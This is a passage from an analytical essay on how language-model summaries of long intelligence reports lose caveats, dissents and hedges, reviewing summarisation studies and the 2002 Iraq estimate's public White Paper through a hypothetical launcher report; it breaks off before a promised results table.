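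Models that reason at length before answering did better still. Li and colleagues call them "nearly immune" to position, though that finding rests on two DeepSeek models. To see why reasoning helped, the researchers looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4 percent of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 27.7 percent, it had failed to cite the most relevant document, and the remaining cases had no clear explanation. Resolving conflicts and judging relevance are also useful in summarising, but reasoning takes more time and computing power.

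The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the other 19 documents were a random sample from the same collection and many of them probably had little to do with the question. Almost every page of an intelligence report is about the same subject.

A language model can find a single fact even in a very long input. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, hid 20 invented snippets of dialogue in the script of the television series *Friends* and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them. In one snippet, Monica says that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. The model answered all 26 questions correctly at every length tested, up to about 647,000 words, or 92 percent of its context limit. But the snippets were unrelated and nothing in the script contradicted them, so the model never had to weigh one against another.

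### Finding a fact and choosing it

A model can use the wording of a question to find the relevant evidence. If the commander's staff ask what the infrared images show, the model can search for "infrared", find page 31 and reply that the launchers were as cold as the ground. If they ask for a 60-word summary, nothing in the request points to page 31, so the model will include the images only if it ranks them above most of the report's other contents. It could answer the question correctly every time and still leave the images out of every summary. Staff who haven't read the report wouldn't know there were infrared images to ask about.

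Position effects are also harder to measure in summaries, because writers tend to put important things first. US analysts have to open with their main message, so a summary drawn mostly from the first pages partly reflects what they wanted readers to notice. To separate the effect of position from that of content, researchers have to move the same passage to different parts of the document and see whether the summary changes.

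Two studies of news changed the order of the articles. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, put sets of three articles about abortion into every possible order. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, changed which article came first in sets of political news. Other researchers left the text in its original order and checked which parts the summaries reflected. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used interviews and product reviews in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used debates in the European Parliament in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. Deng and colleagues, in their tests on novels, also recorded where in the book each fact appeared.

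| Study | Material | Models | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessa and colleagues | Interviews and reviews of up to 4,000 tokens | GPT-3.5 and three small open models | Summaries resembled the opening third most, with a marked tilt in about 6% of cases |
| Deng and colleagues | Novels averaging 101,000 tokens | Six models from 2024 | Recall of details was up to 10 points lower in the middle |
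| Ma | Three articles of 300 to 1,600 words each | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summaries were closer to the first article on one of three measures |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Debates with about 25 speeches each | Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Two small models ignored many middle speakers, while GPT-5 showed the least bias |
| Huang and colleagues | Sets of articles totalling under 5,000 words | 13 open models | No significant effect in 195 tests |

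Ma found that summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first than to the second or third. The second and third didn't differ, so the middle article was represented no worse than the last. Position explained between 4 and 7 percent of the variation in the similarity scores. It had no significant effect on the other two measures, shared wording and factual consistency.

Huang and colleagues found even less, with no significant results in 195 tests. Their tests compared political balance, tone and the coverage of named people and organisations, so they could have missed a dropped caveat. They also varied only the first article, which leaves the middle largely untested. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten of the tests should have been significant by chance alone, so getting none hints that the tests were too strict to detect small effects. Both news studies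 used inputs far shorter than a 60-page report.

The similarity scores from Alessa and colleagues are the weakest evidence of the five. GPT-3.5's summaries of news interviews scored 0.840 for similarity to the opening third, 0.823 for the middle and 0.820 for the end. Those differences are small, and an interview often begins by introducing its subject, which a good summary should repeat. The 6 percent figure counts summaries that were clearly closer to the opening than to the middle, and the researchers did not subtract those that were closer to the middle.

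Deng and colleagues used much longer texts and counted facts, so their results bear more directly on omissions. The models recalled less from passages between 20 and 80 percent of the way through a novel, and larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones. Recall of details fell most, by 10 points, which is a serious loss because the models kept so few details to begin with. But each book came with a question that hinted at where to look, which an open request for a summary wouldn't do. The researchers also didn't move passages around, so the middle chapters may simply have been harder to summarise.

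The debates are the closest match to an intelligence report that includes the views of several agencies. Cunningham and colleagues gave each finished summary to another model, which tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary left a speaker out, the model had nothing to work from and that speaker's score fell to about zero. This happened to many speakers in the middle of the debates when the summaries were written by Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models.

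The larger models did better, but not equally well. According to a curve the researchers fitted to the scores, the average score with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.46 for the first speaker to 0.17 for one halfway through, while with GPT-5 it fell only from 0.50 to 0.42. The first speakers may have made more important points, which would explain some of the drop. But that can't easily explain why the two models differed so much on the same debates.

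Together, the studies suggest that position has a weak effect on summaries of short news articles but can have a strong effect on summaries of longer material, depending on the model. None of them measured how often a current model omits a decisive caveat from the middle of a report.

### Summarising in parts

An obvious remedy is for the software to split the text into parts, and for the model to summarise each part and then merge the summaries. Developers first used this method for books that were too long for a context window, but it also ensures that the model summarises every part of the document. If the software cuts the launcher report into six parts of ten pages, the infrared images on page 31 open the fourth part and compete for space in its summary with nine other pages instead of 59.

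The evidence on whether this works is divided. Wan and colleagues compared a single pass through the whole text with three other methods. They merged summaries of single documents, both in pairs and all at once. They tried incremental updating, in which the model reads one document at a time and revises a running summary. They also summarised the documents in every possible order and combined the results. All of these methods produced less faithful summaries than the single pass. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its first summary or to favour the last document.

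Cunningham and colleagues had more success by giving the parts a fixed structure. For each speech, the model filled in a form with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and a few quotations. In the fuller version of the method, the model then wrote separate summaries of all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals before merging them into one. This significantly reduced the bias in every model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted score for a speaker halfway through rose from 0.17 to 0.26, although the score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias.

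The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A merged summary could mention more of the speakers and still make more mistakes about them. The document's structure may also matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which summarising in parts helped with scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but made summaries worse for every other kind of text. Finished intelligence reports also have a fairly standard structure, so the method might suit them, but researchers would have to test that.

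### What splitting does to a caveat

Splitting a report can separate a caveat from the claim it limits. In the launcher report, the model that summarises pages 31 to 40 isn't given page 1. Its input includes the fact that some launchers were cold on three nights, but not that the report's main judgment depends on whether those launchers are real. With no obvious reason to prioritise the images, it may write a sentence about the port's defences instead, or it may keep the temperature and drop the word "decoys". The model that merges the parts would then receive the claim that twelve launchers moved to Vell and, four paragraphs later, the statement that the equipment there was cold, and it could easily treat the two as unrelated.

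The dissent on page 52 has the same problem. "One agency believes the launchers never left their home base" contradicts the main judgment, but a model given only pages 51 to 60 might treat it as a minor point about where Norland keeps its equipment. Including page 1 with every part would let the model connect the dissent to the main judgment, though it would also give the model more text to process.

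Each stage is also another chance to lose something. If a fact has the same chance r of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving n stages is

chance of surviving = r^n

Suppose the model summarises each of the six parts, merges the summaries into a page and then cuts the page to 60 words. If each stage keeps 90 percent of the important facts, the final summary keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The 90 percent is an assumed rate, and the last cut would probably lose far more than a tenth of the facts.

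Averages understate how many caveats are lost. If a report has equal numbers of prominent facts and caveats, and each stage keeps 98 percent of the prominent facts and 82 percent of the caveats, the average for one stage is 90 percent. After three stages, 94 percent of the prominent facts remain but only 55 percent of the caveats. A test that reported only the average would show 75 percent.

A reader who needs several qualifications together is even worse off. If a summary has a 73 percent chance of keeping each of the five qualifications in the launcher report, and the losses are independent, it will keep all five only 21 percent of the time. In practice the losses would probably be linked, since a model that drops one qualification may be more likely to drop the others, and the chance of keeping all five would then be somewhat higher.

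Incremental updating is more likely to lose facts from the start of a report than from the end, even if the model treats every page equally well. If the report is split into six parts and each stage has a 90 percent chance of keeping a fact, a fact from the first part has a 53 percent chance of reaching the final summary, because it goes through the first summary and five revisions. A fact on page 31 goes through three stages and has a 73 percent chance. The dissent on page 52 goes through one and has a 90 percent chance.

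The same calculation applies when people shorten the model's summary further. A staff officer may condense the model's page into a paragraph, and someone else may reduce the paragraph to a line on a briefing slide. Neither can restore a caveat that was dropped earlier without going back to the report, and the remaining claims may sound more certain at each step.

### How much position matters for page 31

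Pages 31 and 44 of the launcher report are 52 and 73 percent of the way through, so both fall in the stretch where Deng and colleagues found weaker recall. Page 52, at 87 percent, is just outside it. The report is less than half as long as the novels they used, and newer models may handle the middle better, as GPT-5 did with the debates.

Position is probably not the main reason a summary would leave out the infrared images. In the novels, position lowered recall of details by up to 10 points, while the gap in recall between main themes and details was more than 50 points. Moving the images to page 2 might help a little, but a model could still treat them as a detail about temperature. Asking for "the strongest evidence against the main judgment" would probably help more, because it gives the model something specific to find.

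## Caveats and dissents that disappear

A model that gives every page of a report equal attention must still cut material, and caveats, which are statements that limit a finding, are easy to cut. Analysts write several kinds, and leaving them out can mislead readers in different ways. In the table, the weak source and the dissent come from pages 44 and 52 of the launcher report. The other examples are illustrative.

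| Kind of caveat | Example | What a reader might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of scope | The judgment covers Vell and no other port | The other ports are clear |
| Weakness of a source | The main source never saw the launchers | An eyewitness reported them |
| Gap in collection | Cloud hid the port from satellites for most of March | Satellites watched the port all month |
| Assumption | The total of twelve assumes that Norland moved a whole battalion | Somebody counted twelve launchers |
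| Dissent | One agency believes the launchers never left their home base | The agencies agree |

A report can have several caveats and dissents on its first page. In June 2002 the CIA's counterterrorism analysts wrote a paper on possible ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the analysts described their approach in an opening note as "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections". They assumed that any sign of a link could mean great danger for the United States, and they warned of "many critical gaps" in their knowledge. They also recorded that some colleagues saw only "sporadic, wary contacts". A senior CIA official later told the committee's staff that she had asked for "a speculative piece". A summary without the opening note would have presented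 a deliberate stretch of the evidence as an ordinary finding.

### Why caveats go first

Many caveats are grammatically optional. The sentence "According to a man who never saw them, Norland has moved twelve launchers to Vell" is still complete without its first eight words. An editor or a model that shortens it by cutting grammatically optional words will therefore remove the source and keep the claim. Caveats in brackets, footnotes and clauses that begin with "although" are just as easy to remove.

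Caveats also tend to appear apart from the claims they limit. Analysts state their confidence in its own sentence and often put a dissent in a footnote or a separate section. In the launcher report, the claim about Vell is on page 1 and the description of its main source is on page 44, so a model can repeat the claim word for word and leave out the description.

Finally, removing a caveat doesn't change the topic. The summary is about launchers at Vell whether or not it mentions the dock worker, so a reviewer who checks that it covers the right subject will be satisfied. Removing the word "not" would also keep the topic the same, but the sentence would then contradict the report, and a faithfulness check should catch it. The same check may miss a removed caveat, because the report usually does make the claim that remains.

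Repetition probably adds to the problem. The launchers may come up on forty pages of the report and the dock worker on one, so a model that treats repetition as a sign of importance will favour the launchers. Researchers don't seem to have tested these explanations against one another. They have measured the omissions, mostly in summaries of science, where the caveat most often lost is a limit on the scope of a finding.

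### A test on research papers

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether 4,900 model-written summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. Ten models summarised the abstracts of 200 research papers, half from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Three of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

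The researchers looked for three ways a conclusion can go beyond its evidence. It can drop the numbers and apply to a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". It can describe a past result in the present tense, so that "patients improved" becomes "patients improve". Or it can recommend an action when the original only described a finding. They counted a text as generalised if it had at least one such conclusion. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know who or what had written each one, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

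One of the originals reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, either 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial ran for 26 weeks and found no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients, and omitted the doses, the placebo, the trial's length and the lack of effect on body mass index.

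The medical abstracts allow the widest comparison, because every model summarised them. Of the 100 originals, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that also warned the model against inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Warning against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
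| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

These figures understate the problem in the worst models. Only 80 of the 100 abstracts could be broadened, because the other 20 were already generalised. With the plain request, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of those 80, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. Each of the newer models narrowed the claims in only two to five summaries.

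The difference from the abstracts was statistically significant for five of the ten models and borderline for ChatGPT-4.5. For GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models, it could have been due to chance. This does not show that Claude kept every limit, since the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still twice that for the abstracts.

Newer models generally did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is partly because developers train models to produce the answers that human raters prefer. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters explains that raters may favour answers that "sound helpful and widely applicable", even when they are less accurate. The study didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't easily account for Claude, whose developer also uses human ratings.

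### The comparison with human summaries

The researchers also had summaries of the 100 full articles written by medical experts for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 percent of the human summaries were generalised, their odds would be 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or a chance of about 68 percent. On those assumed figures, a model's summary would be a little more than twice as likely to be generalised as a human one, not five times as likely.

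The choice of writers and models also favoured the humans. Specialists write Journal Watch for other specialists, and a university press office might be much less careful. The comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but not Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

The human advantage may not hold everywhere. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study from October 2026, compared model and expert summaries of one medical consensus document on knee rehabilitation and found no significant difference in quality. But the sample was small, some of the human experts had helped develop the document, and the researchers warn against treating their result as proof that models and experts are equally good.

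### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to be accurate made them generalise more often. When the prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true increase could be slight or large. DeepSeek changed most, from 46 generalised summaries to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, improving from 31 to 24.

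Another instruction, to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, made no significant difference overall, but it raised DeepSeek's figure from 46 to 68.

Nobody knows why the warning backfired. The researchers compare it to how people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one, but they call this untested. The warning may simply have led models to write longer summaries. A text counted as generalised if it contained even one broad conclusion, and a longer summary has more room for one.

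The wording of the prompt may also matter a great deal. Rollwage, one of the outside experts in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, said that deeper work on prompts might have improved or clarified the results. More specific instructions did reduce major omissions in the clinical study by Asgari and colleagues. A warning against inaccuracies doesn't specify which facts to keep, so a model can follow it and still drop a caveat. Adding "be accurate" to a request therefore doesn't protect the commander's staff from losing caveats.

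### Do readers want the caveats?

Some of this broadening may serve the purpose of a summary. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts that the models went beyond the wording of the abstracts but questions whether that is always a fault. He argues that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, whereas readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding. The study counts both unjustified exaggerations and reasonable inferences as generalised, so it can't distinguish between them.

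Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad statements can make science more accessible, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. But they argue that a user who asked only for a summary should get the claims in the original.

Later evidence suggests that lay readers don't particularly want broad statements. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees which of four sentences would best report that a treatment had worked moderately well in a study. Sixty-four percent chose the version beginning "This study suggests", and only 6 percent chose the bare claim that the treatment "is" effective. Preferences were similar at every level of expertise. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim in 52 percent of its runs, and in one of them its explanation was that hedging can "dilute the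 message". DeepSeek-V3.1's choices were closer to those of the human participants.

A question about one sentence can't show how many caveats people would tolerate in a whole summary, and many participants disliked "might", which they found too vague. But the same survey gave another reason to be careful with broad claims. Compared with psychologists and biomedical researchers, laypeople thought such claims applied to more people, by about a third to half a point on a five-point scale. Scientists may write "statins reduce heart attacks" as shorthand and expect readers to know the limits. A commander reading about infrared signatures is a layperson on that subject and may not know them.

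It is also doubtful that abstracts are a cautious baseline. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. The model's ratings may contain errors. If the pattern is real, authors remove some caveats when they write the abstract, and the summarizing model then removes more.

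This objection is weaker for intelligence reports, because the analyst included the caveat on purpose and, under ICD 203, a reader should receive the message the analyst intended.

### What newer models do

The models in the 2025 study are now old. Grawitch tried the same prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and it used a single paper. No public study appears to have repeated the full experiment on models from 2026, but two have measured something similar.

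*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. It calls a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify its strength or breadth. One AI agent searched the cited documents for support for each claim, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then compared the claim with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

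Every system produced many such claims. Across four collections of questions, the share was 23 to 32 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 25 to 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 46 to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful family in the 2025 study, but both GPT models did better than both Claude models here. A good result on one kind of summary is evidently a poor guide to which model an agency should trust with another kind.

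The task was harder than summarising one report, since the systems had to find the documents and reconcile them. They also sometimes cited pages they hadn't read. Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. A model that receives the whole launcher report avoids that problem, so these rates may be too high for it. But the launcher report contains conflicting evidence and a disagreement between agencies, the sort of material the systems smoothed over.

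More capable models may be better at recognising a caveat without being better at including it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had studied. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98 percent of them as unstudied. Its ordinary answers stated this plainly only 8 percent of the time, and they overstated what related papers had established. All six leading systems showed a difference of this kind, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made more accurate judgments but showed larger differences. Omitting that a question is unstudied is much like omitting a collection gap from an intelligence summary, because the reader isn't told what remains unknown.

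### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

People drop caveats too, and one case is unusually well documented. On October 1, 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Three days later the director of central intelligence published an unclassified version for the public, known as the White Paper. The two documents had almost the same key judgments in the same order, but many caveats were missing from the public one. The Senate Intelligence Committee later printed declassified passages from both:

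| Subject | Secret estimate | Public White Paper | Missing from the White Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (CW) | "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", it probably held 100 metric tons or more, and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" | A gap in collection |
| Hidden programmes | "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" | The limits of the analysts' own view |
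| A new drone | It is "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", but the Air Force disagrees because its small size "strongly suggests a primary role of reconnaissance" | "most analysts believe" it is probably for biological weapons | The Air Force's dissent and the reason for it |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme, but the Energy Department thinks they "probably are not part of the program" | "some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons | The name of the dissenting agency |

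The chemical weapons passage is a clear example of a caveat that can be cut without making the sentence ungrammatical. The drafters removed an opening clause and rounded the range, but kept "probably". A reader of the White Paper would know that the analysts were uncertain, but not that they had little information.

On hidden programmes, the analysts had admitted that they could see only part of what Iraq was doing, and blamed Iraqi deception. The White Paper turned that admission into a statement about Iraqi behaviour, which made a gap in intelligence collection sound like evidence against Iraq.

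The treatment of the tubes shows how a summary can mention a dissent and still weaken it, because a count of agencies hid the fact that the specialists disagreed with the majority. Four agencies agreed that the tubes were for a nuclear programme, so "most" was true. But two of the four, the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for satellite imagery, collect intelligence and don't weigh evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that do were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for nuclear work, while the Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably weren't. Likewise, the Air Force, which dissented on the drones, was the agency mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones.

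The drafters also added that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". The secret key judgments covered such attacks in another section, as something Iraq would attempt if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported in 2004 that the threatening language wasn't in the secret version. That was true of the phrase, but the excerpted account didn't mention the conditional warning elsewhere in the estimate.

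The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented [the intelligence agencies'] judgments to the public". It also found that not naming the dissenting agencies gave readers an incomplete picture of the debate. Much of its criticism concerned the loss of hedges, since removing "we judge" and "we assess" made assessments look like facts.

### Why the drafters cut them

Their explanations were surprisingly ordinary. The official in charge of the White Paper had told its author to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether the document would name the intelligence agencies as its authors. In a note he called this a "non-substantive suggestion", and he later told the committee's staff that his reasons were purely stylistic. He also thought readers would understand from the heading "key judgments" that the contents were assessments. But a 1998 White Paper on the same subject had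 used "we" only once and kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests", so avoiding "we" didn't require removing the caveats.

The drafters hid the agencies' disagreement over the tubes because, they argued, Iraq could use the rocket explanation as a cover story if it learned that an American agency believed it. This is a serious reason to leave a dissent out of a public document, but it wouldn't apply to a summary for a commander who is allowed to read the whole report.

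The key judgments had already lost some caveats before anyone began the public version. Analysts normally spend months on a National Intelligence Estimate, but they had about three weeks for this one. A State Department analyst told the committee's staff that more time would have let the key judgments "better reflect what was in the back of the book", which mattered because many readers stop at the key judgments. A CIA analyst said the unqualified statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons should have included a caveat from the body of the text. The White Paper then drew on key judgments that were already too strong.

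Congress authorised the use of force a week after the White Paper came out, and the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The case shows that skilled people can lose decisive caveats between a report and its summary, even while they keep the order and most of the wording. It doesn't prove that the lost caveats caused the war, because the secret estimate was wrong too, and a perfect summary would only have given the public a more cautious version of it. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting".

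The case also doesn't show how a language model would behave, since the drafters worked under pressures that a model doesn't face. They had a deadline, secrets to protect and a request from a committee of senior White House and national security officials. Sources disagree about whether politicians also pressured the analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, the committee's Democratic members objected that there was ample evidence of intimidation. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, the haste and a rival intelligence operation at the Pentagon must have created pressure to reach more threatening judgments.

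The comparison with models is therefore about the text being shortened. A person or program following house style or a word limit can easily remove a clause that begins with "although", a footnote or the name of a dissenting agency.

### Pages 44 and 52

The 60-word launcher summary would pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test because it describes particular launchers at a particular port and makes no recommendations. Their method tests for conclusions that are too broad, so it can't detect a missing source or dissent.

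A summary could omit that the main source was repeating a dock worker's account, as the 60-word version does, or it could keep only part of this caveat, as in "a source reports that Norland has moved twelve launchers to Vell". That wording sounds careful, but a reader could easily take the source for an eyewitness.

The mistake could grow as more reports arrive. Suppose a week later another informant describes launchers at Vell, and he also heard about them from the dock worker. A commander who knows about page 44 can ask whether the two accounts are independent, but one who has read only the summary may count the second as confirmation.

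A model that handled page 52 the way the White Paper handled the tubes might write that "most agencies judge that Norland has moved the launchers". That is better than leaving out the dissent, because the commander at least learns that somebody disagrees. But it omits what the dissenting agency believes, which the commander could check by having a satellite look at the launchers' home base.

The name of the agency could matter as much as its view. If it is the one that tracks Norland's air-defence units every day, its opinion deserves more weight than a count of agencies would give it. If it has no special knowledge of the launchers, the commander might reasonably side with the majority. The commander can't tell which is true from the wording in the 40-word summary, "One agency dissents".

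Pages 44 and 52 are also more informative when read together. On its own, a secondhand source is a common weakness, and a single dissent may look like a routine disagreement. But together with the cold equipment on page 31, they fit an explanation in which Norland put decoys at Vell, the dock worker honestly described what he saw, and the real launchers stayed at home. A summary that kept only one of the three details would be more cautious than the 60-word version, but the commander might still not realise that the analysts had described signs of a deception.

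## Hedges that turn into statements of fact

A summary can mention the decoys, the weak source and the dissent and still mislead the commander about the judgment on page 1, where the analysts wrote that Norland has "probably" moved the launchers and that they have low confidence in this. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that shows how certain a claim is. If a model keeps the claim but strengthens, weakens or drops the hedge, the reader gets a different idea of how likely the claim is.

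### What happens to "probably"

Under the ICD 203 scale, small changes in wording move the implied probability a long way:

| Wording | Chance that Norland moved the launchers |
|---|---|
| Norland has probably moved the launchers (page 1) | 55–80% |
| Norland has very likely moved the launchers | 80–95% |
| Norland has moved the launchers | 100% |
| Norland may have moved the launchers | no agreed range |

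Analysts who write "probably" expect 20 to 45 percent of those judgments to be wrong, but a commander who reads the judgments as plain facts expects them all to be right.

The error grows when a decision depends on several judgments. Suppose the report also says that the launcher crews are probably trained to fire at transport aircraft. Flights into Tarn are in danger only if both judgments are true. If the judgments are independent, the chance that both are true is between 0.55 × 0.55 and 0.8 × 0.8, or 30 to 64 percent, so a summary that drops both hedges makes the danger look certain when it could be less likely than not.

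A summary that uses "may" usually understates the likelihood instead. The word isn't on the scale, so one reader could take it to mean 5 percent and another 60. A commander who reads it as a remote possibility might keep flying into Tarn even though the analysts thought the launchers were more likely than not to be at Vell.

### Why a check of the facts can miss it

Whether a fact checker counts a missing "probably" as an error depends on the checker's instructions. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence is consistent even if it omits some or all of the specific details, as long as it keeps the original meaning. A lenient checker could therefore treat "probably" as a detail, though a strict one would treat it as part of the meaning.

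Most fact-checking methods also give each claim a yes or no, as Singha Roy and colleagues point out. That works for a wrong number, but a claim can be slightly or greatly overstated. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) examines another possible problem, whether checkers approve an altered sentence more readily when the prose around it has also changed, as nearly all of it has in a summary.

### How "low confidence" disappears

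A summary can keep "probably" but omit the analysts' confidence level, because the report states that level in a separate sentence. The commander would then know what the analysts think, but not that one more satellite pass could change their minds.

A model might also merge the two ratings. If it combines "probably" and "low confidence" into "Norland may have moved the launchers", it lowers the likelihood, and the reader still doesn't learn that the evidence is poor. Or the model might keep the label "low confidence" and drop the reason for it. From the label alone, the commander can't tell whether to look for a better source, newer images or an answer to the dissent.

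In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a format that would have made it harder to merge a judgment's probability with the analyst's confidence in the sources. It gave the probability as a percentage and the confidence as a letter, according to the National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. The launcher judgment might have read "70 percent, C". The agency later dropped the experiment.

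There is some evidence that format matters to a model too. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, with a warning such as "unconfirmed" either in brackets or in a labelled field of its own. Claude models then condensed batches of eight notes into 25 or 12 words in total. A model that hadn't seen the original notes judged whether each claim had kept its warning. With the 25-word limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced these results:

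| What happened to the claim | Warning in a labelled field | Warning in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its warning | 44% | 21% |
| Kept as a plain fact | 11% | 28% |
| Dropped | 45% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better with labelled fields, keeping 56 percent of the warnings across both word limits, compared with 41 percent. Making the bracketed warning longer didn't help. Writing it as a full sentence, as ICD 203 has analysts state their confidence, raised the figure by 12.5 points for one model and by less than a point for the other. The labels did little for claims whose sources disagreed, so they may not preserve a dissent. The notes were artificial and far shorter than an intelligence report, but the word limits were about as tight as a commander's.

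### Measuring changes in certainty

The most detailed study of hedges in model rewriting is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They imagine a score for how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, and define

certainty difference = certainty of the output − certainty of the source

A positive result means that the model made the claim sound more certain. They then define

certainty distortion = (outputs whose difference is not zero) ÷ (all outputs)

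Suppose a claim on page 1 contains "probably" and scores 0.7 for certainty. One model writes "has moved", which scores 1.0, another writes "may have moved", which scores 0.4, and a third keeps "probably". The differences of +0.3, −0.3 and 0 average zero, but two of the three outputs changed the certainty, so distortion is 67 percent. The researchers also report increases and decreases separately.

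One study used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language.

Scores for single texts were too coarse to show small changes, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each pair directly. They labeled the source and the output "Text A" and "Text B", and the model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a pair as a tie if the two answers picked different texts.

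To validate this judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so people don't share a precise sense of how certain a sentence sounds. The judge was still a better guide to the group's average view than a typical individual, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34.

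### How often models changed the certainty

The table shows distortion in percent for each task. The last two columns show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it:

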